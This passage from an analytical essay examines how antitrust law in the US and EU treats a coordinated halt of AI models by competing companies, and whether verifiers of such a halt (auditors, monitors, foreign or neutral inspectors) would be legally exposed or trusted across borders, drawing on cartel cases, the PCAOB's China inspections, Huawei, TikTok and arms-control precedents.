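A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or sell less. Each member could earn more by secretly breaking the agreement, so cartels need to catch cheating, and a few have paid an outside firm to help. A joint halt looks much like a cartel because rivals promise to withhold a product, each could profit by cheating, and an outsider checks. The companies may have far better motives than a cartel, but their customers still lose a product and may have to pay more for the models that remain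 on sale.

The problem is much smaller when the relying party is a government, because reporting to a regulator is not an agreement with a competitor.

### When a halt becomes an agreement

A company that halts a model on its own is fairly safe under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, covers only joint action, and a company can generally choose for itself what to sell. Hiring a verifier adds a contract, but only for checking the halt. The company should publish the verifier's certificate so that customers and regulators see what its rivals see. Sending it privately to one competitor could look like a signal.

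The legal position is less clear if a company announces that it will halt for as long as a named rival does the same. The announcement resembles an offer, which the rival can accept by halting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight recipients and demanded the same restrictions from each. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to enforcement action. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to propose a price truce to its only competitor.

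Companies may still watch one another and react. If OpenAI read Anthropic's public certificate and independently decided to halt too, that would be parallel conduct, which is lawful without an agreement. To infer an agreement, courts look for further evidence, such as conduct that would have been against each company's interests unless the others did the same. Companies want a verifier mainly to avoid halting alone, and a plaintiff could use that motive as evidence of an agreement.

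If the companies sign a halt agreement, nobody has to infer anything, and the only dispute is whether the agreement is lawful.

A government order largely removes the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys one has not agreed anything with its rivals. Anthropic, for example, disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government directive. Official encouragement does not give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their joint programme to buy up surplus petrol and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

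### The American and European tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts have long read to mean only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. For these agreements, a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it as reasonable.

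Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The Supreme Court set out three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff shows that they could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

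The outcome may depend on which test the court applies. An agreement between leading companies to stop selling their best models limits output on its face, so a plaintiff would argue that it is automatically illegal. The companies would argue that it works more like a product-safety standard, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards. Under that rule, the companies would have to explain at the third step why a filter that blocked dangerous requests would not have been enough.

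Customers who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their loss, and each participant in the agreement is liable for the whole amount. The Justice Department can also prosecute deliberate cartels as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It specifically mentions limits on production and on technical development, so it could apply to a service halt or a joint slowdown in training. An agreement that breaks the article is void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the article has an exemption for agreements that meet four conditions. An agreement must:

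- improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress;
- give consumers a fair share of the benefit;
- impose only restrictions that are indispensable to that benefit;
- leave competition in a substantial part of the market.

A good motive doesn't take an agreement outside Article 101. In 2008 the EU Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to rescue their industry, which had too many plants, by cutting its capacity about a quarter. Processors that stayed in business would pay those that left. The Court held that the plan's object was still to restrict competition, so it could be lawful only under the exemption.

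In 1999, the European Commission granted an antitrust exemption to washing-machine makers with more than 90 per cent of European sales, which had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. It estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. The Dutch competition authority made a similar comparison in 2015 but decided against exempting a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to improve animal welfare by no longer selling the cheapest kind of chicken. It found that shoppers valued the improvements at 82 cents a kilogram but would have to pay €1.46 more.

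In both cases, as in a halt, competitors agreed to withdraw a product that some customers wanted. A halt would be harder to defend by this method, because its main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster, and there is no settled way to measure that reduction. If the halt cost users €500 million and the disaster would cost them €50 billion, the halt would have to reduce the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. The companies would also have to show that the people who lost access to the model were largely the same people it might have harmed, because the Commission looks for benefits to consumers in the affected market. This may be easier to show for a disaster that could harm anyone.

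### Whether a safety purpose can save an agreement

The main obstacle in American law is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's rules stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

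AI companies would be making nearly the same argument if they justified an agreement to halt by saying that competition pushes each of them to release models too quickly. One antitrust expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably stops authorities from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The expert also worries that if safety can justify a restraint, companies will soon ask for other social aims to count too.

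Another expert points to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". American car makers, for example, began to cooperate on reducing exhaust pollution in the 1950s. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using this cooperation to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The three companies had developed a system for cleaning diesel exhaust together and agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

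The companies could reasonably argue that a halt can be much narrower than the engineers' ban on early price competition, which applied to every project, dangerous or not. A halt could cover one model with a known fault for 30 days, while each company kept selling its other models and setting its own prices. The companies could also argue that the halt helps competition. Customers can't easily tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and a serious accident might frighten them away from all AI services. If a short halt kept their trust, companies would have a larger market to compete in afterwards. Courts accept benefits of this kind, at least in principle. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court went somewhat further and told the trial judge to consider whether the universities' joint limits on financial aid had helped poorer students to attend.

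A halt therefore has a better chance in court if it is short, covers a specific fault and leaves every company free to sell something else. An open-ended agreement to withdraw the best models because the industry is moving too fast would probably fail in the United States. It might have a slightly better chance in the EU, because the exemption allows for benefits other than more competition. But the companies would have to prove that nothing milder would work.

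### The consultancy that helped run cartels

The verifier of a halt may be at risk as well as the companies that halt. AC-Treuhand was a Zurich consultancy that worked for makers of heat stabilisers, which keep plastics from breaking down when heated. From the late 1980s until 2000, the makers fixed prices and shared out markets and customers. AC-Treuhand organised and took part in their meetings, collected their sales data and circulated it among them, and offered to mediate their disputes. In 2009 the European Commission fined it €348,000.

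AC-Treuhand argued that it didn't make or sell heat stabilisers, so it had no competition in that market to restrict. Advocate General Nils Wahl, an adviser to the Court of Justice, agreed, but the Court rejected the argument in October 2015. It held that Article 101 covers anyone who knowingly helps a cartel reach its aims, whatever market they work in. AC-Treuhand's services had been directly connected to the cartel's efforts, and the consultancy had known exactly what those services were for.

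AC-Treuhand had done similar work for makers of organic peroxides, another group of chemicals. It kept the cartel's secret papers at its own offices and refunded members' travel expenses, so that their accounts would contain no trace of the meetings. It also calculated how far each member's sales had departed from its agreed share, which is close to what a verifier does in a halt.

Not selling AI models would therefore not protect a verifier, since AC-Treuhand was liable even though it didn't sell chemicals. Being independent and charging the same fee whatever it finds wouldn't help either, since the Court didn't base liability on favouring one member or sharing in the profits. The verifier could also hardly claim ignorance of the agreement, since it has to read it to check compliance.

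Working openly would help the verifier more. AC-Treuhand hid its work, whereas a verifier can publish the agreement, its methods and its conclusion, and invite regulators to watch. It can also refuse to handle prices, divide up customers or settle disputes between the companies. But its legal risk depends mostly on whether the halt is lawful. If a court decided that the companies had formed a cartel, a verifier that had knowingly policed it would be exposed to liability even if it had worked honestly.

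American courts can reach a similar result, because a firm that doesn't compete with the others can still join their conspiracy. In 2015 a federal appeals court held Apple liable for organising an agreement between book publishers to raise the price of e-books, although Apple was a retailer. A cloud provider that also sells AI models would be in a worse position than AC-Treuhand, because it would be policing its own competitors.

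An auditor should insist on a legal opinion before it signs, and preferably a letter from the antitrust authorities that covers its own work as well as the companies'. It should be especially wary of daily payments for breach, which some halt agreements might include, because they closely resemble the fines some cartels impose on members who exceed their quotas.

### What a verifier may tell a rival

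Exchanging information can break competition law even without an agreement to halt anything. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), box makers told one another, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer. The Supreme Court found this illegal because it tended to stabilize prices in a market with few sellers. In 1925, the Court had allowed flooring makers to share average costs and past sales through their trade association, partly because the figures were public and did not identify individual customers.

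Sharing information can break competition law even when it doesn't include prices. British tractor sellers shared detailed sales figures, but not prices, through their trade association. The European Commission banned the exchange in 1992, and the Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998. Four companies had about 80 per cent of the market, and the figures let each of them see the others' sales in small areas. The leading AI companies also form a small group, so a regulator would look closely at anything they shared.

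Sending the information through a third party doesn't make the exchange lawful. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover exchanges through intermediaries. The Justice Department took a similar view of RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 required any private data that RealPage used to train its models to be at least 12 months old.

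For many years American companies relied on a safe harbour in guidance for the health-care industry, which covered only some exchanges of prices and costs. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old. Each figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew this guidance in 2023, but lawyers still use it as a starting point.

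A halt would fail nearly every part of that test. If two companies halt together and the verifier reports that they used 150,000 accelerators between them last week, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. Waiting three months to share the figures wouldn't work either, because a company that has stopped its own service needs to know within a day or so if its rival has cheated, and a 30-day halt could be long over by then.

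The verifier should therefore limit what it reports rather than delay its reports. It can safely tell a rival most of what the rival needs to know, because confirming that a company has halted a model reveals little if the company had already publicly promised to do so.

| Information | Risk if a rival receives it | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the halted model ran | Low, if the halt is public | Publish promptly |
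| Use by exempt customers | Moderate, as it may reveal demand | Report only whether each stayed within its limit |
| Number of accelerators and hours unexplained | High, as it reveals capacity | Give to a regulator; tell the rival only whether the gap exceeds an agreed limit |
| Date on which service will resume | High, as it reveals future plans | Fix and publish before the halt |
| Prices and customers' names | Very high | Remove before the verifier's report leaves the company |

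Using separate staff also reduces the risk. The people who read one company's records should not inspect its rival or advise either company on business. The reports should go to lawyers or safety staff at the rival who have no part in setting prices or planning releases. Companies planning a merger already use such arrangements, which lawyers call clean teams.

With these safeguards, the rival receives little more than confirmation of the halt. A regulator could read the full report instead, but two companies can't arrange that without the regulator's help.

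Safe reporting doesn't make the underlying halt lawful. A verifier could protect every secret and still be helping companies to restrict competition.

### The dispute over a waiver

Companies and officials argued about these rules in the autumn of 2026, mostly in connection with slowing AI development. In his September essay, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between AI companies "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government would not need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but did not think companies needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

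Both could be right. Companies can probably discuss test methods, publish incident reports and admit outside evaluators without a waiver. They take a much greater risk if they discuss how long each will hold back its next model. A waiver for conversations might protect the talks but not an agreement to halt that came from them.

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic* (linked in Vanderpool 2026), alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. It relies heavily on the public replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave to Amodei on the day the essay appeared.

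The plaintiffs also trace the plan to the July statement by AI company staff, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

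The plaintiffs will have the most difficulty proving an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Approving an essay doesn't commit anyone to a date or a speed. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he thought some of the coordination still needed permission, and the law generally protects companies' requests to the government. However, *Interstate Circuit* lets a court infer an agreement if companies responded to a public invitation and then acted on it.

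Subscribers also have to prove that they lost something. They can't easily show how good ChatGPT would have been if OpenAI had trained its models faster. In a service halt, they could name the model they lost and the date, so the same claim would be easier to bring.

No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December. The four companies did not immediately respond when Huamani asked for comment.

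Officials in Washington were mostly hostile to an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A later Law360 report, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies wanted to keep smaller competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

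Congress had shown more interest. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law when Amodei asked for his waiver.

In November the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate "the rollout of new capabilities" need special protection. This question is closer to a service halt than most of the debate is, since it covers what companies offer customers. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. A few experts thought existing law was enough, and one suggested working through a standards body. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination, to avoid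 a "slippery slope". The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many answered, so the poll gives only a rough idea of expert opinion.

### Ways to make a joint halt lawful

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies have more room to work together than the waiver debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes the existing routes as offering different degrees of protection and oversight. The main options for a halt also differ in the protection and oversight they offer.

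| Route | Who could still sue in the United States | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Customers, states and the agencies themselves | Months or years | Too general to settle one case |
| Business review letter | Customers, states and the FTC | Weeks if the Justice Department hurries, otherwise months | Covers only the plan described |
| Statutory exemption | Anyone harmed by conduct outside its terms | Probably a year or more | Hard to pass and easy to write too broadly |
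| Government mandate | Hardly anyone, if companies do only what it requires | Days, if the power already exists | May need a new law |

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they were working on new ones by July 2026. The new guidelines could include an example of a safety halt and describe what a verifier may report. Companies would then know how the agencies read the law, but courts would not have to agree.

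A business review letter is more useful to companies with a specific plan. They describe the plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A request about a halt should name the model, the dates, the verifier and everything the verifier will report. One of the Chamber's experts stressed that the agencies would have to reply promptly. They can do this. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer related requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed. A favourable letter would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing, though it might have influenced the judge.

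Congress could stop such suits with an exemption. The Defense Production Act already has one for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors in the interests of national defence. Officials have to supervise the companies' meetings, and participants gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this exemption in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The Act is mostly meant to increase production, so using it to take AI models off the market would invite a legal challenge. A new exemption for halts could require the same supervision, cover the verifier by name and expire after a few years.

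The Chamber's experts mostly opposed leaving this to Congress. One feared that politics would shape a statute's wording and that changes in technology would soon make it obsolete. Guidance is easier to correct, as that expert points out, but it is also easier for the next administration to withdraw during a halt.

A mandate gives the strongest protection because the companies no longer have to agree among themselves. The White House accord is voluntary, so two signatories that halted models together could not claim that it had required them to. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would set legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. It is aimed at development, but Congress could use the same approach to let a regulator order several companies to halt named models on the same day.

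An American exemption or letter would not protect the companies in Europe. A halt that took a model away from European customers would still have to satisfy Article 101, so the companies would need the Commission's guidance too. Article 101 doesn't apply where a law leaves companies no choice, but an American order might not count if it covered only American customers and the companies chose to extend the halt to Europe. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies may also agree to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty, even if a country that signed it has not fully enforced them, as long as the agreement goes no further than the treaty requires. No such treaty on AI halts exists.

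## Whether a verifier in one country would be trusted in another

Suppose OpenAI halts a model, Microsoft and an American audit firm both certify the halt, and China's government has to decide whether to make a Chinese company halt too. Chinese officials would ask how thoroughly the two firms had checked, as any rival would, but also whether the US government had told the firms what to write.

A government can order a verifier on its soil to hand over evidence, press it to overlook a breach, or forbid it to report one. It might do so if its armed forces still used the halted model, or if it considered the company's lead important to national security. A foreign relying party therefore has to judge whether the verifier is honest and whether its government would let it report truthfully. Fixed fees and independent appointment make honesty more likely, but they don't protect a verifier from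 its own government.

Even a small chance of state pressure can spoil a good certificate. A careful verifier that confirms every real halt and only 10 per cent of false ones can raise a relying party's confidence from 50 to 91 per cent. Now let *s* be the chance that the verifier's government would make it confirm a false halt. The verifier then confirms a false halt with probability

*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)

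If *s* is one in four, confidence after confirmation is only 75 per cent. A relying party that needed to be 80 per cent sure could not act on the certificate if *s* were above about one in six. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate *s* for a real government.

### What the law lets each government do

In the United States, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from a communications provider without a judge's approval, and can forbid the provider to mention it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control under a valid order, wherever the data are stored, so an American cloud provider couldn't keep the records of a halt from the government by storing them in Switzerland. The president can also use emergency economic powers to ban dealings with a foreign party, which could stop an American auditor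 from reporting to a Chinese one.

American law probably makes it easier to silence a verifier than to make it lie, because the First Amendment limits compelled speech and the verifier can go to court. If the verifier issued a statement every week, the relying party would know something was wrong when one failed to arrive, even if the verifier couldn't explain why. But a government can also apply pressure without an order. Pressure like the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products can last for months before a court rules, and an audit firm or cloud provider with large government contracts might give in long before then.

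China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret. Lawyers hired by Huawei have argued that the law does not oblige companies to plant backdoors in their products. The text may support that reading, but a company that wanted to refuse would need a court willing to rule against the security services, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. The Data Security Law of 2021 also bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

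In March 2023 the Chinese authorities also raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. They later fined the firm for carrying out surveys without approval, and they held the employees for about two years. An auditor looking for undeclared accelerators in Shenzhen would be doing fairly similar work.

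### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The longest-running test of cross-border checking is in financial auditing. Many Chinese companies sell shares in New York but use auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has to inspect those auditors, and for more than a decade the Chinese authorities obstructed its inspections.

The Chinese units of the Big Four accounting firms may have been honest, but they could not satisfy both the American and Chinese governments. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, investigated possible frauds, the units withheld documents, arguing that Chinese law forbade them to hand them over. They faced a six-month suspension from auditing American-listed companies, which the SEC replaced with fines of $500,000 each, according to International Tax Review's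 *Sigh of relief for Big 4 in China*.

Congress broke the deadlock in 2020 with a law that threatened Chinese companies with a trading ban if the obstruction lasted three consecutive years. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the agreement, the PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see complete, unredacted audit papers, keep copies as needed, and interview anyone involved. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, said "the real test" would be whether the agreement produced that access in practice, according to the PCAOB.

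The test was well designed. PCAOB (2022) reports that more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They picked from the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. They added one audit after learning something new on the first day, and asked for documents in two batches to see whether the Chinese side would meet both deadlines, which it did. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction. The inspection reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which is some evidence that the inspectors saw real files rather than ones chosen or cleaned up for them.

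Parties to an AI halt could copy the method. Before the halt began, the foreign verifier would ask for the log, the building visit and the interview that the host would least like to grant, and see whether the host agreed. The same three kinds of access would apply easily to machines instead of audits. The method's weakness is that access still went through Chinese officials. The securities regulator arranged for witnesses to appear, and the authorities transferred the documents. An engineer whom the state had summoned to talk to foreigners might not volunteer that a secret copy of a model existed.

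The 2022 result did not settle the question for good. Inspections continued, and the PCAOB published reports, dated December 2025, on one mainland firm and one Hong Kong firm. But in February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement (Roland (2026), *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first such visit by a head of the board. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the Chinese securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards for inspections in China.

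The US government can also exert power over verifiers. The SEC removed four of the PCAOB's five board members and cut the board's pay, according to the law firm Parker Poe's note *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. A 2026 commentary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be*, argues that there is reason to suspect the board's inspectors are under pressure to go easy on the largest audit firms. That suspicion is unproven, but a Chinese official asked to rely on an American inspector could cite both it and the SEC's actions.

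The agreement worked as well as it did because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. A country has a reason to let in the relying party's inspectors if it wants something from that party. In a service halt, it might want access to chips or want the other side to keep its own halt in place, but the second incentive disappears as soon as the other side ends its halt.

### Huawei's software, TikTok's software and Nvidia's chips

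Britain accepted a verifier owned by the company it was checking. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to look for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei indirectly owned the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). But the centre's engineers held British security clearances, British intelligence officials directed the technical work, and a board that included senior officials reported every year. Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

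The centre did report bad news about its owner. For 2015–16, the oversight board accepted the centre's assurance that any risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016)). Two years later the board could give "only limited assurance" (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*), partly because the centre couldn't confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. A verifier of a halt has the same difficulty when it can't tell whether a company's log matches what the machines are doing. The next report attributed the flaws to problems with "basic engineering competence", the South China Morning Post reported, and British officials did not blame the Chinese state.

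None of this persuaded the United States, which pressed its allies to exclude Huawei. In May 2020 it restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment built with substitute chips, and in July ordered its networks to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027. Ten years of inspection had given the British government a fairly detailed view of the risks, but had persuaded no other government, and the American restrictions led Britain to remove Huawei anyway.

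TikTok offered the United States a similar bargain. In 2022 it began sending American users' traffic to Oracle's cloud to ease fears that its Chinese owner, ByteDance, could spy on Americans or shape what they saw. It also proposed that Oracle, an American company, inspect its source code and build the app from the inspected version. American officials rejected the plan. The Justice Department later told a court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

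A deal that closed in January 2026 put TikTok's American business into a joint venture, of which ByteDance kept just under a fifth. Oracle owns 15 per cent of the venture, hosts its data and audits its compliance with the security terms. An accountant would call that a conflict of interest, but the US government seems to have cared much more that the auditor was American and that the Chinese owner had lost control. Verifying a halt is easier than checking whether two billion lines of code are safe, because the verifier only has to look for one model. But a relying party that insists on a verifier from its own country for the code will probably insist on one for a halt too.

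China took much the same attitude to Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, and no public evidence has contradicted the denial. Chinese authorities nonetheless discouraged companies from buying the H20. The location checks in the Chip Security Act were still only proposed, but that was enough to make an ordinary product suspect. A signed message from an Nvidia chip would convince few Chinese officials, because Nvidia holds the certificates behind it and the American government can put pressure on the company. American officials would be just as wary of a signed message from a Huawei accelerator.

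### Who may inspect a weapons site

Arms-control treaties deal with this distrust by regulating the inspectors' nationality. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, needs a country's consent to assign an inspector there, and the country can later withdraw it. This lets hosts keep out suspected spies, but it also lets them weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, who made up about a third of the core team working in Iran.

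The Chemical Weapons Convention gives host countries less power to reject inspectors. A country may reject names on the list of inspectors in advance, but once it has notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team. If one country accuses another and demands a surprise "challenge" inspection, nobody from either country may join the team, though the accuser may ask to send an observer. No country used this procedure in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules for challenge inspections are untested.

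A halt agreement could easily adopt the timing rule. Each side would strike names off a list of inspectors before the halt and have no veto afterwards. Excluding both sides' nationals would be harder, because most people who can find a hidden computing job on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators have worked for American or Chinese companies.

### American-approved monitors abroad

Some exported American computing power already has an outside monitor. KAUST, a research university in Saudi Arabia, runs the GPUs of its Shaheen III supercomputer under an American export licence. The US Commerce Department approved the professional-services firm Alvarez & Marsal as the university's security consultant. The firm's paper *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues that such independent monitors should become a regular part of large, risky exports. The paper discloses that the firm has a commercial interest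 in the idea, since it sells the service, and that members of its team, while at another firm, helped design the controls at G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that the paper presents as its other success.

The paper is about keeping American chips from helping adversaries, but its controls overlap with what a halt would need. The operator screens users, including remote ones, before they log in, approves each project individually, and keeps an inventory of hardware by serial number. The monitor checks continuously and reports to the licensing authority. If Anthropic halted a model that also ran in a Gulf data centre with such a monitor, the monitor would already be on site, know the machines, and have a duty to report.

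Alvarez & Marsal call KAUST and G42 "flagship proofs, not yet a population", because both had backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licence terms. They expect a programme starting from nothing to need 12 to 36 months and a single-digit percentage of its total cost, and they say people with the right mix of skills are scarce. Checking what a system is used for remains "only partially solved", because monitors, like cloud providers, must choose between reading customers' confidential data and relying on measurements that may not identify the use.

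A monitor that answers to the Commerce Department mainly reassures that department. The operator accepts the monitor to get the chips, much as Chinese companies accepted audit inspections to keep their American listings. A Chinese relying party would see a firm that could lose its American approval if it displeased Washington. Such monitors also don't watch smuggled chips. The paper cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

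### Inspectors from both sides

The most direct solution is for each country to send its own inspectors to the other. Neither then has to trust the other's verifier, and a government can't easily order a foreign inspector to lie. Brazil and Argentina have done this since 1991 through a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites.

Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, give the fullest version for AI in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They call it whole-lab inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access, could question employees, and would have read-only access to corporate messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of security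 can see, without the power to operate the systems. AI agents would help search the records for possible violations.

The proposal is meant to slow AI development, for example by restricting AI systems that do AI research on their own, and not to verify a service halt. Its central claim is that this needs political will but no new technology, because companies already log experiments and computing jobs, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Access to these records would also work fairly well for verifying a halt, since inspectors could search the logs for the halted model.

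Sceptics object that no country would let a competitor's inspectors read its companies' secrets, and that equipment that could check compliance without exposing those secrets is not yet robust enough. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of what the inspectors would see. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems. Governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks and tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre. On this view, a country that raced ahead would soon leak its methods to its rival anyway, so letting inspectors in would reveal little more.

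The reply probably holds for general research ideas, which spread quickly between laboratories. It is weaker for model weights, customers' conversations and classified work, because a theft might fail, may be incomplete and could be exposed. Inspection would give the other government lawful, lasting access and regular contact with staff it might want to recruit. The argument also assumes that security will stay poor, though companies and governments are trying to improve it. However, a halt requires less access than a slowdown, so the parties could exclude research messages and most code from inspection and keep the logs, the machines and the interviews.

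Hidden machines are the other gap. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing declared computing power with production and sales records from the main chip producers, and checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks could expose a large secret training project, but probably not someone running a halted model on eight smuggled chips.

Gaining access may be the hardest part for a foreign verifier. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet China Economic Net, reports that a delegation from a US congressional commission visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026 but failed to get meetings with some leading Chinese technology companies. The commission was not neutral, having urged tighter export controls the year before, but it had asked only for meetings. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so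 a Chinese inspector in California might need a licence to see some of the evidence.

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases. That is a fair precedent for access between enemies, though a warhead, unlike an AI model, can't be copied in minutes. Inspections under the New START treaty, however, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Either side can end an exchange of inspectors by refusing them entry. This matters less for a short halt, because the other side can resume its own service the same day.

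Foreign inspectors can also be biased, because a government that no longer wanted the halt might encourage its inspectors to find a breach. A joint report by inspectors from both countries, with room for each side to record its objections, would at least show outsiders what the two sides disagreed about.

### A neutral country or an international body

Moving the verifier to Switzerland or Singapore would put its staff and files beyond the direct reach of the US and Chinese governments. Neither side would have to let the other's officials into its data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have checked and that can test confidential records without revealing them. A neutral country would be a natural place for it.

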